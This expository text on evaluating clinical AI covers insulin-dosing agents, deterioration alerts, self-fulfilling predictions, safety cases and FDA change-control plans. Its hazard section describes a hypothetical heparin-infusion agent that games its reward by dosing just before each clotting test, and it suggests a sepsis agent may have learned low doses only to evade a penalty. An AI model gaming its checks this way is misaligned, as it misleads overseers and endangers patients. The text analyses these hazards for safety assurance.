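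*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. The team kept the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions hidden and compared them with what happened. A trial of that size can miss rare dangers. If a policy recommends something dangerous for one patient in 1,000, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,052 admissions is 65 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 patients, and someone has to recognise the danger when it occurs.

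Silent running, in which a model's output doesn't affect care, reveals less about a policy than about a prediction model. If a model predicts a ten-day stay, the team can compare that with the actual stay, but if a policy recommends more insulin and the patient gets the usual dose, nobody learns what the larger dose would have done. Silent running also doesn't test how the policy handles the states its own decisions would lead to, because the patient's next state follows from the existing treatment.

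For an insulin pump, the team should also add up the disagreements, since an extra 0.05 units every five minutes comes to 14.4 units a day. In real use, falling glucose would probably make the policy cut back before it gave that much. The team can check this in the simulator.

### Advice that clinicians may refuse

RL-DITR went through most of these steps before its first use on patients. Its developers first compared its doses for 40 past patients with those of 15 doctors, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. Its average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. For patients at another hospital, the panel compared RL-DITR's plans with the treating doctors' plans without knowing which was which. It preferred RL-DITR's in 64 per cent of cases, and in 66 per cent at a second review at least two weeks later.

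These results show that specialists find the doses sensible, but specialists can approve of a wrong dose, so the results don't show that patients do better. The developers also found that patients had better glucose control when their actual doses were close to those RL-DITR recommended, but this is the same kind of evidence as VentPilot's extra days.

The system was then used with 20 patients, and specialists at the bedside judged each plan. In the feasibility trial that followed, doctors treated 16 patients with its advice for five days. They could refuse any recommendation, but adopted 90.2 per cent of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4 per cent in the first 24 hours to 85.5 per cent in the last 24, while time below the range barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent.

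The improvement is large, but without a control group nobody knows how much of it RL-DITR caused. All 16 patients were in hospital, where meals are regular and staff check glucose several times a day, so many would probably have improved under ordinary care. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients that is compatible with a true risk of up to 17 per cent over five days. The trial was meant to test feasibility, and it did show that the system could work on a ward and that doctors were willing to use it.

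A high acceptance rate can mean that the advice is good or that the doctors have stopped checking it. One way to find out which is to give the same doctors practice cases in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong.

For a pump used at home, the nearest equivalents are letting the agent set doses while patients stay overnight in a clinic under observation, and having it propose new settings once a week for a clinician to approve.

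### A randomised comparison

The same hospital group in Shanghai later ran the kind of trial that RL-DITR lacked, though for a different system. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) report it in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They don't call the system reinforcement learning, and they cite another paper for its algorithm. A review of randomised trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes it as driven by machine learning. The trial therefore shows how to test a learned insulin adviser, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning works.

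The researchers randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals. For five days, 75 received doses that the system recommended and a doctor confirmed, and 74 received doses that senior specialists chose. Everyone wore a glucose sensor, which was used only to measure the outcome and not to choose doses.

Patients spent 76.4 per cent of the time in range with the system and 73.6 per cent with the specialists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the system if they could rule out a loss of more than 6 points, or 86 minutes a day. The system met that criterion, since the lower end of the interval is a loss of only 2.7 points. But the interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the system is better than the specialists.

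Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9 per cent), so the result almost entirely reflects the system's own doses. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well doctors would catch a bad recommendation. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar, but with 75 patients the true risk could still be as high as 4 per cent. The patients were in specialist wards for five days, and Ying and colleagues say that longer trials in broader settings are needed.

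As with the REINFORCE messages, what a trial can show depends on its control group. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an agent that kept learning during the trial. After two months, its users took 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages, but not significantly more than people who got messages at random.

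When doctors can't easily treat one patient with the system and the next without it, a trial can randomise wards instead of patients. In a stepped-wedge design, every ward starts with usual care, and the wards switch to the system one after another in random order. Since care may improve over the same months for other reasons, the analysis has to compare wards that have switched with wards that haven't yet.

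### Results that should stop a project

The team should write down which results would make it stop before each stage begins, because after two years' work it could explain away almost any disappointing figure. Some of these criteria are matters of judgement, and the numbers below are suggestions.

When a policy is tested on past records, an effective sample of fewer than about 100 patients is too small to tell a useful policy from a harmful one. If survival is around 80 per cent, the margin of error with 100 patients is still nearly 8 points. The project should also stop if a random or do-nothing policy scores as well as the trained one, or if the trained policy's advantage disappears when the team adjusts for how ill patients were at the start. Better records or a policy closer to current care may solve the problem, but trying more algorithms on the same data until one passes makes it worse.

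The policy should outperform a well-tuned conventional controller in the simulator, because a learned policy that only matches it adds risk without benefit. A severe glucose low that the conventional controller would have avoided is a reason to stop, even if average glucose has improved. An advantage that depends on one particular set of virtual patients is also a reason to stop.

During silent running, the project should stop if the inputs are missing or late so often that a fallback rule would make many of the decisions. It should also stop if clinicians reviewing the stored recommendations find a dangerous one and the team can't explain it. Blocking that recommendation isn't enough, because the same fault may produce other dangerous ones the reviewers haven't seen.

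Once clinicians receive the policy's advice, repeated refusals for the same kind of patient suggest that the state lacks information doctors can see. It is equally serious if doctors accept most of the deliberately wrong recommendations in practice cases. Their approval is then no safeguard, and the policy should not be used on patients on the assumption that doctors will catch its mistakes.

In a randomised trial, an independent committee should follow the results and stop the trial if harm crosses a limit set in advance. Deaths and severe lows need limits separate from the average reward, and the committee should also review results for the sickest patients separately. The system has not passed if the confidence interval at the end of the trial includes a loss larger than the agreed margin, even if its average result is slightly better than the doctors'.

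## Using predictions, fixed rules or conventional control instead

A prediction with a threshold is enough unless the agent's actions change the patient's later state and the best action now depends on the actions that will follow it. Checking both conditions first can save a team the effort of building and testing a learned policy.

In the Bellman equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If actions don't affect the next state, their values differ only by their immediate rewards, as with the vital-sign agents of Shaik and colleagues.

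Real alerts change what happens, because a nurse comes and may treat the patient. But whether to alert now hardly depends on later alerts, since the system can always alert again in 15 minutes. The designer can therefore treat an alert's whole effect as its immediate benefit, and only needs to predict which patients would gain from one. Insulin dosing is different because a dose given now is still working when the pump chooses the next 20 or 30 doses, which limits how large those doses can safely be.

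A rough model can show how much planning ahead helps. In the remote-monitoring model of Tamizholi and colleagues, a rule that looked only one step ahead would monitor a patient intensively only at level 1, the only level from which the next step can bring a crisis. In the six-level example, that rule's expected cost is at most 1.3 per cent higher than the best policy's. In the 20-level case, its expected cost for a patient at level 12 is more than 20 times the best policy's.

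Even in the 20-level case, the team may not need reinforcement learning. The best policy is a threshold, so a fixed rule with the right threshold does equally well. The team can calculate that threshold if it can estimate the costs and the chances of improvement. Reinforcement learning is worth considering when consequences extend over many decisions and nobody can write a usable model of them.

### Setting an alert threshold

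Suppose a supervised model predicts that a ward patient will deteriorate within 24 hours with probability $p$. Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing a deterioration that staff could have treated, and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs $p\,C_M$ on average and alerting costs $(1-p)\,C_F$, so the system should alert when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If clinicians would accept 19 false alarms to catch one deterioration, $C_M$ is 19 times $C_F$ and the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent.

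In a made-up ward of 1,000 patients, 20 deteriorate. The model correctly assigns a risk of 40 per cent to 25 patients, 8 per cent to 75, 2 per cent to 100 and 0.25 per cent to the other 800. The last three columns give the total harm, measured in false alarms, if missing one deteriorating patient is as bad as 9, 19 or 100 false alarms.

| Alert when risk is at least | Alerts | Deteriorations caught | False alarms | Cost (miss = 9) | Cost (miss = 19) | Cost (miss = 100) |
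|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 | 10 | 15 | 105 | 205 | 1,015 |
| 8% | 100 | 16 | 84 | 120 | 160 | 484 |
| 2% | 200 | 18 | 182 | 200 | 220 | 382 |
| 0% (everyone) | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

The lowest value in each column is at the threshold the formula gives, which is 10, 5 or 1 per cent. This is a good model. If we pick one patient who deteriorates and one who doesn't, it gives the first a higher risk about 91 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This percentage is the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of how well a model separates the two groups. Yet when a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms, 84 of the 100 alerts at the best threshold are false.

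The threshold depends on the ward as well as on the model. If prompt treatment prevents the harm in only a quarter of cases, a miss is as bad as 4.75 false alarms instead of 19, and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. False alarms can also do more than take up staff time, since a sepsis alert may lead to antibiotics that the patient doesn't need. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol for a randomised trial of such alerts, therefore lists antibiotic-free days, resistant bacteria and *Clostridium difficile* infection among its safety outcomes.

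The formula needs calibrated risks, meaning risks that are correct on average. If only 2 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 5 per cent deteriorate, staff get 49 false alarms for each true one at the threshold, instead of 19. Many hospital scores aren't probabilities. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses an index with a red alert at 60 or above. It chose that level after finding the tool oversensitive. A team with such an index can count how many past patients at each score deteriorated and set the threshold from those counts.

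### Randomised evidence for warning systems

The strongest result for a supervised warning system comes from CONCERN, which calculates an hourly risk score from how nurses document their patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses often sense trouble before the vital signs change, and then check the patient more often. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, cites vital signs taken in the middle of the night and extra doses of as-needed medication as examples. The score appears in the patient's chart without interrupting anyone.

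The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems and covered about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital on units with CONCERN and 0.95 per cent on the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports a 35.6 per cent lower risk of death, a 7.5 per cent lower risk of sepsis and 24.9 per cent more unplanned transfers to intensive care. It also reports an 11.2 per cent shorter stay, but *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) says a 2026 correction reduced that to about 4 per cent.

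Randomising whole units makes sense because everyone on a unit uses the same charts. It also gives the trial less information than randomising 60,000 patients separately would, since patients on a unit share staff and tend to have similar illnesses. The extra transfers suggest how the system could have saved lives, by getting patients to intensive care sooner.

A later analysis by the same team gives weaker support for that explanation. Among 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, patients from CONCERN units were less likely to die. But a system that prompts more transfers will also move some milder cases. If 20 of 100 transferred patients die and the system adds 25 milder cases, of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20 to 16.8 per cent without saving anyone. The main result avoids this problem because it compares all patients on the units.

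Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of warning systems outside intensive care. Their main analysis of deaths covers six trials with 13,716 observations. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than under ordinary care.

| Type of system | Deaths (95% interval) | Transfers to intensive care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
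| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Every interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The table leaves out CONCERN, which included intensive care units and had over four times as many admissions as these trials had observations. In CoMET, one of the trials of predictive models, clinicians tended to move the patients they thought sickest into beds with the display, a serious flaw that would make the display look worse than it is.

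One large trial found that a predictive system reduced deaths, but there is no good evidence that predictive systems do so in general. No randomised trial has directly compared a predictive model with a fixed rule. A hospital choosing between them has better reason to consider how staff will respond to the alerts than which algorithm produces them.

### Before-and-after studies

Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied automatic notifications to rapid-response teams, the specialists who assess deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. They used the same RWJBarnabas index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the rollout, the death rate fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent, and the share of stays with a rapid-response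 call rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Those death rates imply 24 per cent lower odds of dying, but the reported reduction after adjusting for patients' risk is 18 per cent. The adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent effect, and some of the rest may also reflect differences in risk. Besides the notifications, the hospitals introduced staff training and alerts in the records, so the study can't separate their effects. Nurses who know a score matters may also record more vital signs, which would bring milder cases into the high-risk group.

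*Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of sepsis screening with data from 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service, found 5 to 12 per cent lower odds of death after hospital trusts introduced their screening tools. Deaths may already have been falling before then. When the researchers allowed for earlier trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three trusts.

A fixed alert threshold allows a better comparison without randomisation, because patients just above and just below it are almost the same, except that staff get alerts only about those above it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with 9,938 patients at one hospital. The alert reduced the combined risk of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4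 percentage points. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Fewer calls and transfers also aren't necessarily good for patients, since transfers rose in CONCERN while deaths fell.

The evidence for low blood glucose in hospital is at an earlier stage. Researchers at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles trained a recurrent neural network on 143,124 admissions to predict hypoglycaemia within 24 hours. HealthDay's *Model IDs Inpatients at Risk for Hypoglycemia Within 24 Hours* (2026) lists its inputs as medication, laboratory results, diet orders and how much of each meal the patient ate, grouped into four-hour windows over the previous five days. These windows are less of a problem here than in reinforcement learning, because the model doesn't have to work out which dose caused which reading. The researchers also evaluated the model on current patients. The Pathologist's *AI Model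 Predicts Inpatient Hypoglycemia* (2026) describes prevention as a possibility, and only a trial in which clinicians act on the warnings can show whether the tool prevents hypoglycaemia.

### False alarms and ignored alerts

An accurate alert can help a patient only if clinicians act on it. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients with high-risk alerts, which clinicians were free to ignore. Clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4 per cent of these patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06 per cent of the patients who were reassessed or treated and 2.07 per cent of the rest.

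This is weaker evidence for responding than it looks, because the clinicians' decisions determined which patients were in each group. They may have ignored alerts about patients they thought beyond help. Timing could also distort the comparison, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would count as not reassessed.

More alerts can lead to fewer useful responses. In the made-up ward, suppose staff answer 90 per cent of alerts when the 40 per cent threshold produces 25, but only 50 per cent when the 8 per cent threshold produces 100. They then help 9 patients who deteriorate under the first threshold and 8 under the second. In this case, sending an alert does affect the value of later ones, which is an argument for planning ahead. But a limit on the number of alerts may solve most of the problem, and it's much easier to test.

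Simple rules can also stop repeated alerts. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a system that updates its predictions every 20 minutes but silences alerts about a patient for six hours after the first. Without that pause, a patient who stayed above the threshold for six hours would trigger 18 pages. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the RWJBarnabas system holds back alerts for patients already in intensive care or comfort care, or who had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the last six hours. Six hours is a long time for a patient who is getting worse, so a large rise in risk should override the pause.

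The comfort-care rule also deals with a limitation of any risk score. A high risk of death doesn't mean that treatment would help, and after a low-glucose warning the nurse still has to decide whether to offer juice, reduce the insulin or check the sensor.

### When treatment hides the danger

Confounding affects supervised learning as well as offline reinforcement learning. The model only predicts outcomes, but the outcomes in its training data depended on treatment. Suppose 100 patients have had their insulin and eaten little, and 40 would develop low glucose if nobody acted. Nurses notice 75 of them and prevent every low. Among the other 25, 10 lows occur, so the recorded risk for the whole group is 10 per cent. A model trained on these records, with an alert threshold of 15 per cent, would never alert staff about such patients. If nurses came to rely on it and stopped looking, the number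 of lows would rise from 10 to 40.

The model's prediction is correct for patients under the old standard of care, but a nurse deciding whether to act needs to know the risk if nobody acts. Estimating that risk requires randomised data or records of everything that influenced the nurses' decisions. A supervised model used to estimate it therefore has the same weakness as an offline agent.

### Predictions that bring about what they predict

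*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer and reserves it for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

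The paper gives no figures for this example, so suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in simulations that did not assume unusually large treatment effects.

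A useful warning system can have the opposite problem, appearing less accurate because it prevents deteriorations. Suppose 100 patients have a 40 per cent risk of deteriorating and 900 have a 2 per cent risk. Alerts for the first group lead to treatment that cuts their risk to 10 per cent. This prevents 30 deteriorations, but the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.63, and someone may switch the system off because it seems to have failed. Retraining the model on the new records could be just as bad, because the model would estimate the high-risk group's risk at only 10 per cent. If the alert threshold were 15 per cent, the alerts would stop and the group's risk would return to 40 per cent.

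Calibration has the same difficulty. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that made no difference. Their proofs assume that everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was introduced, and the results on harm also assume a single yes-or-no feature. Hospitals are rarely so simple, so a change in AUC alone can't show whether patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

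Predictions also go wrong when circumstances change, a problem usually called drift. Gleason points out that charting varies between units and nurses, and that nurses on a busy shift may enter vital signs late. A staff shortage could therefore change CONCERN's scores even when the patients are no different. The scores might also affect their own inputs, because a nurse who sees a high score may check the patient more often, which would raise it further. However, an independent study reproduced the approach with data from 208 American hospitals, so the link between charting and deterioration isn't limited to the hospitals where CONCERN began.

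### Copying clinicians

A supervised model that imitates clinicians recommends an action, which a risk score doesn't do. The developer doesn't need a reward, and off-policy evaluation is more reliable because the policy stays close to the clinicians' decisions in the records.

A model trained to copy doctors can choose better than they do. If each doctor chooses the right dose for a certain kind of patient 70 per cent of the time, a model that always picks the most common dose is right every time. The model has to pick the most common dose rather than the average. If half the doctors give no insulin and half give 10 units, the average is 5 units, which none of them chose.

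Imitation can't correct a mistake that most doctors make. It also misses reasons that aren't in the data, and its errors can build up, as Ross and Bagnell described.

These weaknesses matter less if the model only flags unusual decisions. It could notify a doctor that colleagues nearly always reduced the dose in similar cases, and the doctor could reconsider or carry on. The model is also a good baseline for judging a learned policy.

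### Conventional control of insulin

For insulin, the answer to both questions at the start is yes, but commercial pumps manage without reinforcement learning. The simplest method is feedback control, which sets the dose from the gap between the patient's glucose and a target. With $e$ for that gap, a standard feedback controller delivers insulin at the rate

$$u = u_{\text{basal}} + K_P\, e + K_I \int e\, dt + K_D\, \frac{de}{dt}$$

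The first term is the patient's usual background rate. The second responds to the current gap, the third (the integral) to a gap that has persisted, and the fourth to how fast glucose is changing. Engineers choose the three constants.

Insulin is difficult to dose because it takes an hour or more to have its main effect. Suppose glucose is 180, the target is 110 and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 50. Lowering glucose by 70 seems to need 1.4 units. But if one unit from an earlier dose has yet to take effect, the total of 2.4 units would bring glucose down to 60, which is too low. The right extra dose is 0.4 units. Feedback controllers in pumps such as the MiniMed 780G therefore reduce the dose to allow for insulin that is still working.

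Model-predictive control deals with the delay directly. The controller contains a written model of how glucose responds to insulin, and every five minutes it solves a problem such as

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \ \sum_{k=1}^{N} (g_k - g_{\text{target}})^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (u_k - u_{\text{basal}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le u_k \le u_{\max}$$

Here $g_k$ is the glucose the model predicts after $k$ steps if the pump delivers the doses $u_0, u_1$ and so on. With $N = 36$, the predictions cover three hours. The controller calculates the best series of doses, delivers only the first, and repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives. A wrong prediction therefore affects one dose before new data can correct it. The Omnipod 5 uses this kind of control.

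This is planning ahead, as in reinforcement learning, but with a model that people wrote and can check. An engineer can work out a limit on its behaviour by hand. If a unit of insulin never lowers this patient's glucose by more than 75, insulin alone can't take it below 70 as long as the amount still working stays under

$$\frac{g - 70}{75}$$

At a glucose of 180, the insulin dose limit is 1.47 units. The same limit would work for a learned policy, but with a written model engineers can also explain and predict the doses within it. After a bad dose, they can compare the predicted glucose with the real one and find, for example, that the patient had eaten without announcing the meal. A neural network's action value combines the prediction with the preference for one outcome over another, so engineers have no separate prediction to check.

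The limit depends on the estimate that each unit lowers glucose by 75. If exercise increased that drop to 100, the 1.4 units in the example would still be within the limit but would take glucose from 180 to 40. Someone also has to choose the target and the weight $\lambda$, which is a form of reward design, and the calculation leaves out consequences beyond three hours.

A team can fix part of this by learning only the model's parameters. Supervised learning can estimate each patient's insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly they respond to insulin, and update it weekly while the controller and its limits stay the same. A clinician can compare a sensitivity of 50 with last month's 45, but nobody can compare a network's weights this way.

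### Matching the method to the task

Messages fall between alerts and doses because each has a small effect, but too many can make people ignore them. A weekly limit may be enough to prevent that. In the walking trial described earlier, the learning agent didn't significantly outperform random messages, so a simple schedule is a serious alternative.

| Task | Does the best action depend on later ones? | Simplest adequate method | Reason to consider reinforcement learning |
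|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting | Slightly, through alert fatigue | An early-warning score or a prediction, with a threshold and a limit on repeats | Frequent alerts change how staff respond, and limits don't solve it |
| Choosing monitoring intensity | Yes, sometimes strongly | A threshold calculated from a small written model | Nobody knows how much closer monitoring helps, and the service can learn this within set limits |
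| Messaging | Somewhat, through annoyance | A schedule with a weekly limit, and a randomised test of which messages help | Effects differ between people and change over time |
| Dosing insulin with a pump | Yes, strongly | Feedback or model-predictive control with hard limits | A learned policy beats a well-tuned controller in independent simulators and then in a randomised trial |

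## Making the safety case and keeping it valid when the system changes

A team has to persuade a hospital, and usually a regulator, that its system is safe enough to use, whichever method it chooses. A safety case is a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence to support each reason given. It also lists the conditions under which the argument holds, because a change in any of them can make it invalid.

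The insulin limit from the discussion of conventional control is a small example of a safety case. The claim is that insulin alone won't take a wearer's glucose below 70. The argument is that the pump adds no insulin once the amount still working reaches $(g-70)/75$, and that a unit lowers this wearer's glucose by at most 75. The evidence is a test of the software and the wearer's own records. The condition is that the wearer's sensitivity stays at or below 75, but going for a long run can raise it above 75 even when the pump has no fault. The safety case should name who is responsible for noticing when this happens.

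### One glucose system in three versions

Suppose a company wants a system that prevents dangerously low blood sugar in adults with type 1 diabetes who live at home. In the online version, an agent sets the insulin pump's doses and updates its policy every week using data from all wearers. In the offline version, the company trains the policy on past records and freezes it at release. In the alert version, the existing pump still sets the doses, and a supervised model warns the wearer when low blood sugar is likely.

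| Claim | Online learning | Fixed offline policy | Supervised alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dose exceeds the hard limit | Software tests can show this, whatever the agent learns | Software tests can show this | The existing pump's approval covers its doses |
| The company has tested the version now in use | True after an update only if the company tests each one first | True | True |
| Severe lows are no more frequent than with the existing pump | A trial supports the versions that ran during it, but not later ones | A randomised trial can support this | A randomised trial can support this if wearers respond to alerts as they would at home |
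| The agent has no harmful way to earn its reward | Every update reopens the question | Tests can find some harmful ways but can't rule out all of them | Doesn't apply, because the model takes no actions for reward |
| The system stays safe as wearers change | This is the reason to choose online learning, but it needs evidence from long use | No evidence without monitoring | No evidence without monitoring |

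Severe lows are rare, so evidence about them accumulates slowly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they happen less than once in 100 years of wear, the company needs about 300 years of wear without one, which a thousand wearers provide in 16 weeks. The offline policy stays the same throughout those weeks, but the online agent goes through 16 versions, each with about 19 years of wear. Even if no severe lows occur, 19 years is only enough to rule out a rate above roughly one every six years.

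The company can combine evidence from successive versions if the versions are nearly the same. A safety case for online learning must therefore rest mainly on things that stay fixed, such as dose limits, the maximum distance from the approved policy, and the tests each update must pass.

### A checklist of hazards

A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven hazards, which make a useful checklist. The questions in the table apply them to the glucose system.

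| Hazard | Question for the glucose system |
|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Do some wearers differ from everyone in the training data? |
| Insensitivity to impact | Does training count a missed low as worse than a false alarm? |
| Black-box decisions | Can an engineer find out why a dose was wrong? |
| Unsafe failure mode | What happens when the sensor loses its signal? |
| Automation complacency | Do wearers still question a surprising dose? |
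| Outmoded practice | How quickly can the company change the system after a drug safety alert? |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | Do the system's own actions shape the data for its next version? |
| Negative side effects | Does better glucose control cost the wearer sleep? |
| Reward hacking | Is glucose good only when it counts towards the reward? |
| Unsafe exploration | What is the largest untried dose the agent can give? |
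| Unscalable oversight | How much must the wearer or a clinician enter or check each day? |

The last four come from a general framework for AI safety by Amodei and colleagues. Challen and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary agent that controls an infusion of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much heparin causes bleeding, so staff regularly measure how long the blood takes to clot. The agent could hack its reward by giving a pulse of heparin just before each test, so the results look good even though clotting is poorly controlled between tests. It could also explore with dangerously large doses, delay the patient's other medicines, or settle on a strategy that requires inconveniently frequent and expensive tests.

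Challen and colleagues' 2019 description of these four hazards as "merely theoretical" in medicine no longer fits all of them. Agents have since learned during trials on people, including one that adjusted insulin doses, and researchers have produced reward hacking in a glucose simulator.

Oversight has also become more pressing as software begins to interact with patients directly. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had received US clearance for what it calls the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. If such systems reach many patients, clinicians won't have time to read every exchange.

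### Testing the AI Clinician against four hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues applied a formal safety method to the AI Clinician, the sepsis agent discussed earlier. The method, Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), links each hazard to a requirement for the model and then to evidence that the model meets it. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, two of which give too little treatment and two too much.

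In the table, blood pressure is the mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

| Situation | Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | How often clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
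| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians made one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2 per cent. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. It did significantly better than clinicians on three of the hazards, but not on the fourth, which had only 661 cases. Festor and colleagues then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The new version recommended a hazardous decision at 18,929 decision points, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians.

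The improvement is small, with only 12 per cent fewer hazardous decisions. A hard rule could have blocked all of them, but that might also have been wrong. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, perhaps deliberately. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need unusually high blood pressure, and the data probably still included some people receiving end-of-life care. Referring these decisions to a doctor would be safer than either a penalty or a ban.

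The retrained agent also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was treating neglected low blood pressure. But any dose, however small, avoids the penalty for the first hazard, so the agent may have learned to recommend low doses just to avoid that penalty. Counting hazardous decisions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved safety without substantially reducing performance, but their evidence about performance is poor. They estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained policy at 90 and the clinicians' decisions at 0. If survival earned 100 points and death lost 100, as in the original system, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die under the original policy, and 0 would mean that about half the clinicians' patients died, when far fewer did.

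In a safety case, the study could support the claim that the agent recommends four known hazards less often than clinicians did in past records. The study didn't test how doctors would use the advice. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, an account of the project, describes deployment as the next stage.

### US rules for changing an approved device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a company makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without applying again. The details are in the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025.

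A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's, so that small losses can't add up over many updates. A retrained model that passes can go straight into use. If the model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the company needs a new submission to claim this, because the plan doesn't cover it.

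The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs its own updates, which it calls continuous learning. It suggests that companies set boundaries on these updates and discuss them with the agency first. The plan should also specify how often updates happen and whether every device changes in the same way or adapts to a hospital or patient. For the glucose system, "weekly changes of up to 5 per cent, never more than 20 per cent from the approved dose settings" is specific enough to test, unlike "the agent will continue to learn from experience". *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

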